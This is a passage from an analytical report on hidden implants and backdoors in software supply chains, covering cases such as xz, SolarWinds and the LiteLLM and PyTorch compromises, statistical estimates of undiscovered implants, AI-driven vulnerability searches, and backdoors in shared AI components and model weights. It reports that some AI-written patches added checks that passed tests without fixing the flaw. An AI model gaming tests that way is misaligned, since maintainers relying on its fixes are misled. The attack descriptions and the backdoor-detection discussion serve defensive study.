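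These checks work against outsiders because they detect changes that have no legitimate author. They are much weaker against someone who already has the right to make changes. The maintainer of event-stream, a small JavaScript package, handed it to a volunteer who had offered to help, and the volunteer then added code to steal bitcoin. People found the code when they investigated a warning that it was calling an encryption function JavaScript's developers had marked as obsolete. As with xz, the attacker had gained trust legitimately and then made a technical mistake.

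The SolarWinds attackers avoided code review in another way, by inserting malicious code while the company's systems were assembling the program. The source code that employees could read did not contain it. FireEye found the malicious code only because it was investigating the theft of its own hacking tools.

Juniper is the best example of routine review finding a backdoor planted by a patient attacker, although finding it took about three years. Juniper's firewalls used Dual_EC, a random number generator that the US government had standardised and that many cryptographers suspected of hiding an NSA backdoor. Someone replaced one of the generator's fixed numbers with their own, which could let them decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls. Lohn notes that Juniper also found a second implant, a fixed password, which had also survived in released software even though a casual reader of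 the code could have spotted it.

Large hijacks on npm, the JavaScript package registry, follow a different pattern. The attacker steals a maintainer's login, publishes a malicious update to everyone at once, and tries to collect passwords or cryptocurrency before somebody intervenes. Security companies scan new npm releases automatically and have become good at spotting these updates. But the updates are short-lived partly because a hijacker can profit in an afternoon and doesn't need to stay hidden.

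The table covers only a small selection of implants that were caught, so it cannot be used to estimate the probability of detection. It still favours the pessimists' view of implants designed to stay hidden for a long time. Routine checks caught the noisy implants within hours or days, while most of those that lasted a month or more were discovered through a mistake, a leak or a victim's investigation.

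### A suspicion that proved wrong

A suspected backdoor sometimes turns out not to exist. Elliptic-curve cryptography helps protect much of the world's web traffic, often with standard curves that the US government published in 2000. The NSA had supplied the "seeds", the numbers from which anyone can calculate the curves, without saying where the seeds came from. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, writes that cryptographers had reason to worry, because the NSA did put a backdoor in Dual_EC. They feared that the agency had tried vast numbers of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency understood.

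*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) retells what had been the best available story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds, that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke sentence about deserving a raise. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of its Claude model without mentioning that story. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The NSA had generated the seeds with drand48, an ordinary random number generator, starting it from the time on a computer's clock.

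In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the procedure to verify the answer and explained why that answer makes a backdoor so unlikely. Even if the NSA had chosen the clock time deliberately, it had only about 63 million seconds to choose from in 1997 and 1998. Allowing 16 candidate curves for each second gives about a billion choices, or 2^30. The most worrying attack that cryptographers had proposed needed 2^70 choices, about a trillion times as many.

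The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves more than covers them.

The suspicion lasted more than two decades, even though specialists had mostly stopped worrying about it. It could be settled cleanly because a proposed recipe for the published numbers either reproduces them exactly or fails. Suspicious code rarely allows such a test, since a reviewer cannot test why the programmer wrote it that way.

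### What AI searches found in 2026

AI has made deliberate searching much easier. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the best models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In the standard version of that test, the model receives a description of the flaw and must trigger it, which is easier than finding an unknown one. But models have also found many unknown flaws. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed twelve flaws, all found by an AI system from the company Aisle. Some of them dated from the late 1990s.

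The largest public effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model. The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without exposing the problem. Such finds show that decades of reading and testing had left serious flaws in heavily used code, as the pessimists suspected, and that a systematic search can now find some of them.

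Far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analyzed Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026.

| Status | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All candidate findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public register | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
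| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The last five rows add up to the 7,349 in the register. Fixed flaws make up about 4% of the valid findings listed there and under 0.6% of all candidates. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the failure. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use the model to fix their own software without the fixes being recorded in Anthropic's register. Garrity himself, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number the register marks as fixed. He found that attackers had used only two of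 them.

Many candidates may also not be real vulnerabilities. By October, people at Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and he was still undecided on nine. Curl has had years of close scrutiny, so a larger share of reports may be real in neglected projects, but each false report still took up a maintainer's time.

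Writing the repairs is difficult too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked one route but left another open, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and six flaws are a small sample, but the result suggests that maintainers cannot simply rely on a model to clear the backlog.

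Delay is riskier if other people can find the same flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's register rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck interprets as others finding and fixing the flaws first. Some duplicates may instead be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice, so the count doesn't measure how often others rediscover flaws. PHP2Shell is a better example. Silcock (2026) says in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two teams found it using models from different companies, OpenAI and Google.

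Attackers can use similar tools. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to fix the flaw in secret. AI has therefore strengthened the optimists' claim that people can find flaws by routine search, but it has also made leaving a known flaw unfixed more dangerous.

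### Whether these searches would catch implants

Few tests have used deliberately planted flaws. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux developers a few patches that looked helpful but would have introduced security holes. Their paper presented the method as a practical way to slip vulnerabilities into open-source software. After a public row, the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board examined the patches and concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored all the invalid ones. The experiment used too few patches to give a reliable estimate of how often human reviewers would miss a planted flaw.

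In February 2026 the software company Quesma tested whether AI models could find backdoors it had hidden in several open-source network programs. The models were given only the finished binaries, the form that computers run, and standard tools for analysing them. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Most of the models also reported backdoors in clean programs, which shows why a hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Newer models are much more capable and would probably do better.

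False alarms can quickly swamp a search. Qu trained a model to flag kernel changes that introduce bugs, and on changes from 2024 it caught 92.2% of the bad ones while wrongly flagging 1.2% of the safe ones. Judging by its reported precision, about half the changes in the test were bad. Implants are presumably far rarer. If one change in 100,000 contained an implant, and the model did as well on implants as on accidental bugs, then among a million changes it would catch about nine of the ten implants and raise about 12,000 false alarms. Someone would have to check them all, which would be hard, judging by Anthropic's backlog.

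A tool that finds accidental flaws, such as a forgotten length check, should also find backdoors made to look like them, known as bugdoors. Fixing the flaw removes the vulnerability even if nobody learns why it was there. Some of the old flaws that AI searches have found, and that were assumed to be accidental, could be bugdoors. The published totals do not separate deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

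Using a model to search public source code for faulty logic should work much less well on implants like the one in xz. The script that activated it was only in the release package, so the model could easily have missed it. A better search would compare the package that users receive with the public repository and investigate any difference. Developers can automate much of that comparison, but it would not expose an implant that a trusted maintainer had put in both places.

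Attackers can also run the same models privately and rework a planted flaw until none of them flags it, whereas nobody disguises an accidental flaw to evade better tools.

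## What a few survivals prove about undetected implants

The world has come through Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor without a known catastrophe, and people have caught only a handful of implants that patient attackers built to last. These facts offer limited reassurance, because three events are a tiny sample and a count of caught implants leaves out any that nobody has caught. A few simple formulas show how much such evidence can establish. The results depend heavily on the detection probability, *d*, which is the chance that someone finds an existing implant within a stated period or by a stated test. As before, *p* is the chance that a flaw ends in serious harm.

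### Three good outcomes

If each flaw had the same chance *p* of causing serious harm, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all three turned out well was (1 − *p*)^3. Statisticians often set the upper limit on *p* at the value that makes such a run 5% likely, which here is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. Three survivals therefore rule out only a very high risk. Even if *p* had been 50%, all three would have turned out well one time in eight.

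Counting PHP2Shell as a fourth good outcome lowers the limit to 53%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 good outcomes in a row.

A Bayesian calculation starts with an opinion about *p* and adjusts it to the evidence. If someone begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, their average estimate is 1/2. After *n* good outcomes and no bad ones, the average falls to 1/(*n* + 2), or 1/5 after three. Most of that drop comes from the very pessimistic starting point. Someone who began by treating every value from 0 to 10% as equally likely would move only from 5% to about 4.7% after the same three outcomes.

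Assume for illustration that resilience means a 99% chance of coming through each flaw safely and luck means a 70% chance. Three safe outcomes are then (0.99/0.70)^3, or about 2.8, times as likely under resilience as under luck. Someone who thought resilience and luck equally likely beforehand should now give resilience a 74% chance, and someone who gave it 20% should now give it 41%. If luck meant a 90% chance each time, the ratio would be only 1.3. The record therefore favours resilience, but too weakly to settle an argument between people whose initial estimates were far apart.

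These calculations assume that the three flaws were equally risky, although they gave attackers very different kinds of access. If the risks differed, the 63% limit still holds for their average, but we can infer little from it about any one flaw. If Heartbleed and Log4Shell had carried no risk, xz could have carried a 95% risk and the chance of three good outcomes would still have been 5%.

The outcomes may not have been independent either. The same thing may have protected the world each time, such as a preference among the most capable attackers for quiet spying over destruction. If so, the three outcomes are closer to a single observation, and in the extreme case the ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.4 and the upper limit rises to 95%.

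People also group these flaws together partly because none of them ended in catastrophe, and a list chosen that way will always show a perfect record. SolarWinds, whose attackers did get into government departments, could reasonably join the list. Starting from the same uniform prior, adding this one bad outcome to the four good ones raises the average estimate of the chance of a bad outcome from 17% to 2/7, or 29%. That SolarWinds sold closed software is a weak reason to exclude it, because Heartbleed and xz are hardly more alike.

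Finally, some serious harm may have gone unnoticed, especially long-running espionage. If such harm had a 50% chance of going unnoticed, the chance of no *known* harm would be 99.5% per flaw under resilience and 85% under luck. The ratio for all three flaws would then fall to 1.6.

### Selection by discovery

Research on human extinction describes another way survival can mislead. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model in which *P* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that humans survive it. Observers exist in a share 1 − *P* + *PQ* of all possible histories, and histories with both observers and a catastrophe make up a share *PQ*. If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, half of all histories include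 a catastrophe, but only 9% of the histories with observers do (0.05/0.55).

That effect does not apply to software. If attackers had used Log4Shell to shut down hospitals across a continent, billions of people would still have been alive to observe it. The absence of a known catastrophe is therefore evidence, though three cases provide little of it.

The software record is filtered differently, because it includes only the implants that somebody has found. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have planted 100 implants. Twenty are clumsy, each with a 50% chance of discovery, and 80 are careful, each with a 1% chance. On average, people will find ten clumsy implants and 0.8 careful ones, so clumsy implants will make up 93% of the known cases but only 20% of all cases. Anyone who studies the known cases will conclude that attackers usually make mistakes.

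This filter distorts estimates of how many implants exist, how good they are and how long they last. It can also make the outcomes look better than they were, because an implant caught early becomes a famous near miss, while one that a spy agency uses successfully for ten years may never become known.

### How many implants one discovery implies

If *N* implants exist and each has the same detection probability *d*, people will find about *Nd* of them. So if people have found *F* implants, the total is about *F*/*d*, and about *F*(1 − *d*)/*d* are still hidden.

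The table applies this formula to one discovered implant, such as xz, and to five, the number of implants listed earlier that lasted at least a month. The values of *d* are assumptions. The last column gives the largest number of hidden implants that would still leave at least a 5% chance of finding no more than one.

| Detection probability *d* | Hidden, from one find | Hidden, from five finds | Upper limit on hidden, from one find |
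|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 19 | 95 | 91 |
| 1% | 99 | 495 | 471 |

With a single find, chance alone can change the answer by a factor of about five. The choice of *d* changes it by a factor of almost a thousand, and *d* can't be calculated from the finds.

The formula also assumes that every implant is equally easy to find. In the example with 20 clumsy implants and 80 careful ones, an analyst who took *d* from the clumsy implants would estimate that about 11 were hidden, when the true number would be about 89.

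When nobody has found any implants, the formula wrongly gives zero hidden implants whatever the value of *d*, so it is better to calculate an upper limit. If a search had a 50% chance of catching each implant and caught none, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level is four. If the chance was only 5%, the limit is 58. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that few implants exist, unless the searchers have shown how likely they are to catch one.

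### Estimating the stock from attackers' behaviour

We can also estimate the number of hidden implants from how often attackers succeed in inserting them. If implants enter widely used software at a steady rate and the number hidden is stable, that number equals the insertion rate multiplied by the average time an implant stays hidden. The same rule gives the number of people in a shop from how many enter each hour and how long they stay.

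Suppose ten well-funded groups each run three operations at a time, and one in four operations gets an implant into released code. If each operation takes two and a half years, roughly as long as xz took, the groups would add three implants a year. If implants lasted 33 days on average, as the xz backdoor did, there would usually be zero or one undetected at any time. If they lasted about four years, like the average repaired vulnerability, there would be about 12, and if they lasted 20 years, there would be 60. Only the length of the xz operation and the two shorter lifetimes come from evidence; the other inputs are assumptions.

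The rate at which programmers introduce accidental flaws can at least be roughly estimated. In *Curves of Error*, Geer (2019) multiplied 100 billion lines of new code a year by an old rule of thumb, 40 flaws per thousand lines, to get 4 billion new flaws a year. If those flaws lasted four years on average, the steady-state stock would be about 16 billion, most of them ordinary bugs of no use to an attacker. But Geer notes that the largest open-source package collections were growing by 23% a year. If flaws had been growing at that rate too, the current stock would be nearer 9 billion, because earlier years would have added fewer flaws, and more of the stock would be recent flaws that nobody had yet had time to find.

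Nobody has a similar rule of thumb for implants. Accidental flaws arise wherever people write code, and *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that their supply is effectively unlimited. An implant requires someone to want it, pay for it and get it past other people. The number of accidental flaws in a program is therefore a poor guide to the number of implants, which could easily be zero.

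### Why known lifetimes are too short

The mean lifetime of implants that people have already found can be far below the mean for all implants. Suppose attackers plant one noisy implant and one quiet implant every year for ten years. Noisy ones last a month. Quiet ones have the same chance of being discovered each year and last 20 years on average. The mean lifetime of all the implants is therefore about ten years.

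By the end of the decade, people will have found all or nearly all of the ten noisy implants, but only about two of the ten quiet ones. Those two will have lasted about three years on average, since no lifetime recorded by then can be longer than a decade. The mean lifetime of all the known implants will be about seven months. Multiplying that by two new implants a year gives an estimate of one hidden implant, when about eight quiet ones will still be in place.

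Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They can correct for it because they know who those patients are and how long each has survived so far. The Kaplan–Meier method is a standard correction. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2004) reports that Chou and colleagues used it on operating system bugs and estimated a mean lifetime of 1.8 years. The method needs a list of the cases that have not yet ended, and no such list exists for undiscovered implants.

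### Comparing two searches

A single search is not enough to estimate both the number of flaws and the searcher's hit rate. Ten finds could mean 20 flaws and a hit rate of 50%, or 200 flaws and a hit rate of 5%. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) avoids this problem by using results from several inspected items. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, instead uses the overlap between two searches of the same place.

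Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the program has about 100, which is 40 × 30 / 12. Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undetected.

*The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) recommends a small correction that reduces bias. In this example it gives (41 × 31 / 13) − 1, or about 97 flaws. Even if every assumption holds, the usual 95% range runs from about 65 to 129, so the teams might have missed anywhere from 7 to 71 flaws.

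The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true of software. Suppose that half of 100 flaws are easy, with a 60% chance of being found in each search, and the other half are hard, with a 5% chance. Each team would find about 32 flaws and about 18 would be on both lists, which gives an estimate of 58 flaws instead of 100. The easy flaws create most of the overlap, so the teams seem to have covered more of the program than they have. Two teams that use the same tools also make the estimate too low, because they tend to find the same flaws. If the teams look in different parts of the code, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

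Implants are the worst case for this estimate, because attackers may test them against every common search method before release. If the program in the first example also contained 50 implants that neither team could detect, the teams would still find 40 and 30 flaws with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. The estimate covers only flaws that at least one search has some chance of finding.

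### What researchers have counted this way

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for more than three decades. Geer describes a 1993 study in which Vander Wiel and Votta applied it to design reviews at Bell Labs, treating each reviewer as one search. They could not control how hard real faults were to find, so they simulated reviews on a computer to see how much the estimates would be distorted when the method's assumptions failed. They recommended sorting faults into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately, provided that each group included some faults found by more than one reviewer. That advice does not help with implants, because searchers may not have found any in the group that matters most.

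*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a practical version for security testing. A code review team leaves the vulnerabilities it finds in place, and the company then checks how many of them its testers find independently. The result is of limited use if programmers add flaws faster than anyone can count the old ones. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* explains the general method to programmers, but with invented figures. In 2015 Geer knew of nobody who had used these techniques to estimate the number of zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. He suggested hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same target.

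Geer also describes a variant called removal-capture, in which one team searches twice with equal effort and removes what it finds the first time. If the team catches *n*₁ in the first search and *n*₂ in the second, the starting number is about *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂). In his example, the team catches 78 frogs and then 57, which gives about 290. A steady flow of patches from year to year might mean that there are too many flaws for repairs to make much difference.

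In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh apply the variant to a hypothetical AI system that finds 800 flaws and then 720 more, which implies 8,000 at the start. They conclude that vulnerabilities were probably always dense and that people lacked the means to find them. The surge of AI finds in 2026 makes this plausible, but the formula would be hard to apply to real AI searches because the second search may well use a newer model. If the newer model finds more flaws than the old one did, the formula gives a negative number of flaws.

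All these methods assume that one discovery does not affect the chance of another. In a doctoral dissertation on models of vulnerability discovery, Ozment found that researchers often failed to check this assumption. It fails for Heartbleed, because news of flaws in similar software led Neel Mehta to read OpenSSL's code.

Another family of estimates avoids counting hidden flaws. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats automated testing as a search for new species. If testers have recorded *n* encounters with bugs, and *s* of the bugs appeared only once, the chance that the next encounter will involve an unseen bug is about *s*/*n*. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies this estimate to ordinary users instead of testing machines. In simulations with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate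 averaged 29%, compared with a true average of 28%. The paper presents the estimate as a cautious upper bound, but it is cautious only on average, and in those simulations it was at least as high as the true figure just 53% of the time.

How often users encounter a bug is a sensible measure for a release decision, because a bug that few users meet matters less than one on the sign-in page. For implants, the same measure could be dangerously reassuring. An ordinary user would never have triggered the xz backdoor's hidden commands, so if the backdoor had been fast and free of errors, its importance as measured by user reports would have been almost zero.

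### Planting flaws to measure detection

The most direct way to measure *d* is to plant flaws and see how many a search finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this on a large scale in a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, the teams worked on real open-source projects written in C and Java.

In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 59 challenges for that round, a rate of about 37%. In the 2025 final, the systems together found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code (54 of 70). Some accounts give 86% because DARPA also described the final as having 63 challenges. A detection probability can evidently change a lot in a year, although the two rounds used different code.

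The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, the hidden-stock formula would put the number missed at 18 × 0.23 / 0.77, or about five. Five is hard to believe for 54 million lines of code. By Geer's rule of thumb, that much code should contain about 2 million flaws, and if even one in 10,000 was a vulnerability, there would be more than 200 vulnerabilities. Probably either the systems did not search all the code equally or the planted flaws were unusually easy to find. In both cases, the hit rate for planted flaws is not a safe estimate of the hit rate for flaws that occur in other ways.

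The nearest published measurement for implants is the 49% detection rate that the best model achieved in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026). But the testers had pointed the model at the right programs. In practice, someone must also choose to examine the component and then take the warning seriously. If people examined 10% of components this thoroughly and followed up 80% of correct warnings, the detection probability would be 0.10 × 0.49 × 0.80, or about 4%. One find would then imply about 24 hidden implants, compared with about one at a detection probability of 49%.

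### Learning more from each case

Since more cases arrive slowly, another approach is to learn more from the existing ones. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses how organisations draw lessons from rare events. They can examine an event in more detail or simulate experience they never had, including near-histories, which are events that almost happened. The paper also considers whether the resulting lessons are reliable and valid, because an organisation can agree on its history and still get it wrong.

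The number of people who found the xz backdoor is more informative than the fact that nobody was harmed, because it allows a rough estimate of the chance that nobody would have found it. In about a month, only one of the many people running the affected versions traced the symptoms to a backdoor. Suppose the number of finders in a month varies randomly around some average. One finder suggests an average of one, in which case nobody would find the backdoor in 37% of such months. But a single observation is compatible with any average from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the chance of no finder could be anything from 0.4% to 97.5%. We also know about the backdoor only because somebody found it, so low averages are more plausible than this calculation suggests.

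Insurers have a more formal way to use near-histories. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) proposes listing alternative outcomes for each past event, each with a loss and a probability. One example is the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, which erupted in 1995 for the first time since 1630 and later destroyed the island's capital. Before 1995, counting only eruptions would have put the yearly risk at roughly 0.3%. But the volcano had also shown three periods of unrest in a century, which Woo treats as possible failed eruptions. If each period of unrest had a one-in-three chance of leading to an eruption, the yearly risk was about 1%.

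This example makes the method look better than it is, because Woo knew the outcome. With xz, nobody knows what would have happened. Every percentage here is invented, and two reasonable people could fill in the table very differently.

| Step in the near-history of xz | Optimist's guess | Pessimist's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds the backdoor before the April releases | 40% | 80% |
| The attacker then uses it before anyone finds it | 20% | 70% |
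| That use causes serious harm | 30% | 70% |
| Resulting *p* | 2% | 39% |

Both sets of guesses fit the known facts. The main objection to near-histories is that they are easy to invent, and people tend to invent the ones that suit what they already believe. Woo estimates at least a 10% chance that the informant who revealed a 1994 plot against the Eiffel Tower would have failed. That estimate may be sensible, but no record of similar informants supports it.

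Better evidence can reduce the problem, as aviation shows. Near misses between aircraft can also be read as resilience or luck, but surveillance equipment counts them. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports a month of data from John F. Kennedy International Airport, in which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times in 148,883 interactions, or about once in 18,600. For software, nobody counts the implants that reviewers almost accepted or the suspicious errors that engineers noticed but did not pursue.

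A near-history is also more convincing if it changes only details known to have varied. Debian could plausibly have adopted the quieter version of xz a week earlier, because the timing depended on one developer. Researchers could also test parts of the story by giving volunteers isolated machines with a slow, faulty library and counting how many trace the fault to its source. The result would not show what the attacker meant to do, but it could replace the guesses in the table's first row with measurements.

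### What the software record allows

In a comment on *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier on Security, 2017), a reader suggested that if discoveries are random and independent, one can estimate how often people discover flaws from how often they rediscover them. This gives two more values to try for *d*, besides those from planted flaws. None of these values was measured on a patient attacker's implant in ordinary use.

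| Borrowed value of *d* | What it measures | Hidden implants per find |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | AI systems finding planted flaws in a contest | 0.3 |
| 49% | The best AI model finding backdoors in a test | 1 |
| 15–20% in a year | Rediscovery of flaws in heavily searched products | 4–6 |
| 5.7% in a year | Outsiders publishing flaws that a private group had kept secret | 17 |

Given the five known implants that lasted at least a month, these values imply from one or two hidden implants to about 80. The estimate also depends on the time allowed for discovery. If the yearly chance of discovery stayed at 5.7% for five years, about a quarter of the implants would be found, and the last row would fall to three hidden implants for each one found.

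The true number could lie outside this range. Rediscovery rates describe flaws that at least one person had already found, so they probably overstate the chance of finding a well-disguised implant. At a detection probability of 1%, five finds would imply about 500 hidden implants. But few groups have the patience for an operation like the one against xz, and those that do may have found it easier to use accidental flaws. There may also be no comparable implant in widely used software today.

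The record is evidence against there being many hidden implants as noisy as the one in xz, because people would have stumbled on more of them by now. It puts almost no limit on the number of careful ones. More years without a catastrophe would narrow the estimate of *p* only slowly. They would barely improve the estimate of how many implants remain hidden, because that depends on how likely ordinary checks are to catch a skilled attacker's implant, which nobody has measured.

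## Implants in shared AI components and tests of finding them

With AI models, researchers have at least tried to measure how often a search finds an implant, because training a backdoor into a model and asking other people to find it takes fairly few resources.

Shared AI components include the code libraries that build and run models, the files that store the models, and the weights in those files, which are the numbers a model learns in training. An implant in a library is ordinary malicious code, but an implant in the weights contains no code for a malware scanner to recognise. Attackers have repeatedly compromised libraries and model files. The evidence on implants in weights comes almost entirely from experiments, in which searchers did well at finding strong, simple backdoors but much worse at finding other kinds.

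### Code libraries

Three compromises of AI libraries are well documented.

| Library | Date | Hidden lifetime | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, nightly build | December 2022 | About 5 days | Not public |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | About a day | Google banned users whose machines were mining cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | 69 minutes | A bug in the malware crashed a computer |

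PyTorch is one of the main libraries for building AI models. Its developers publish a stable version and a nightly build with each day's changes. In late December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, under the name of a component that PyTorch distributed from its own server. Python's installer gave the public registry priority, so people who installed the nightly build on Linux got the malicious copy. PyTorch (2022) reported that the package sent out SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The project did not say who noticed the package or how many machines lost data, but the news site BleepingComputer counted over 2,300 downloads.

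The malicious code ran only in programs that explicitly loaded the component, and it was never in the stable version. Staged release similarly kept the xz backdoor out of the main stable Linux distributions. According to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

Ultralytics publishes a package for recognising objects in images, which people had downloaded about 61 million times by the end of 2024. That December, an attacker exploited a weakness in the automated system that built its releases to add a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the attack to 4 December. By the next day, users of Google Colab, which lets people run code on Google's computers, were complaining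 that Google had banned them for suspected abuse. Others noticed unusual processor use, as Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* reports.

The developers released clean versions, but on 7 December the attacker published two more malicious ones, which remained available for about eight hours. The first sent details of each infected machine to a public web service whose free accounts stored only 100 requests. Linux machines reached that limit in 43 seconds.

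PyPI keeps records of how some releases were built, and investigators used them to reconstruct the attack. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the versions of 7 December had no matching activity in the public code repository, because the attacker had uploaded them directly with an old access token. The versions of 4 December had valid records, because the project's own build system had published them. A check for missing records would have caught only the 7 December pair.

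LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface, so it often handles the account keys for all of them. It was downloaded 95 million times in a month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*. The developers believed the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

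Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that attackers published one malicious version of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 and another at 10:52, and that the AI company FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48. The first version stole passwords and keys only when a program loaded the infected part of LiteLLM, while the second ran whenever any Python program started. But the malware itself started a new Python program, which set off the malware again, and the copies multiplied until they crashed FutureSearch's machine. FutureSearch called this "a bug in the malware".

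An attacker's programming error therefore exposed LiteLLM's malware, as slowness exposed the xz backdoor. The LiteLLM malware was discovered in an hour and the xz backdoor in a month, probably because a crash is much harder to ignore than half a second of processor time. If the attackers had stopped at the 10:39 version, no computers would have crashed, but automatic scanners might still have flagged it within hours, as they do with hijacked npm packages.

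The number of victims is uncertain. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* (Shi's AI Notebook) reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. That is plausible for a package with about 2,200 downloads a minute, since many users would have stayed on older versions. But the exposure must have lasted longer than 46 minutes, because discovery alone took 69 minutes. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) puts it at "just a few hours". People who ran the project's official packaged version were not affected, because it specified an exact, older release of each component.

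*GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) refers to a later compromise of both mistralai, a library for using the French company Mistral's models, and guardrails-ai, which checks what models produce.

The implants in the table stayed hidden for less and less time, but this may not mean that defences improved, because the LiteLLM malware was also the most disruptive of the three. All three payloads began taking data or computing time immediately, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who would wait two years, as Jia Tan did.

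### Model files that run code

People have long shared AI models in pickle, a format that Python programmers use to save almost any kind of object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions. A malicious file can therefore run commands as soon as somebody loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as ordinary malware, which existing scanners can look for.

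The scanners flag far more models than have been confirmed as malicious. Protect AI, a security company that scans models for the public hub Hugging Face, reported that by April 2025 it had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. It did not say how many of these models were malicious. JFrog, another security company, reported in February 2024 that it had found about 100 models on the hub with harmful code. It suspected that security researchers had uploaded some of them.

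False alarms are common because legitimate models use some of the same Python functions as malware. During the Ultralytics attack, two of the hub's scanners flagged several of the company's model files, and some users concluded that the attacker had tampered with those files too. Schulz and colleagues examined the files and found only a harmless use of a common function. In 2025 JFrog, which was promoting its own scanner, claimed that it could rule out 96% of the false alarms from the hub's existing scanners and had found 25 malicious models that those scanners had missed.

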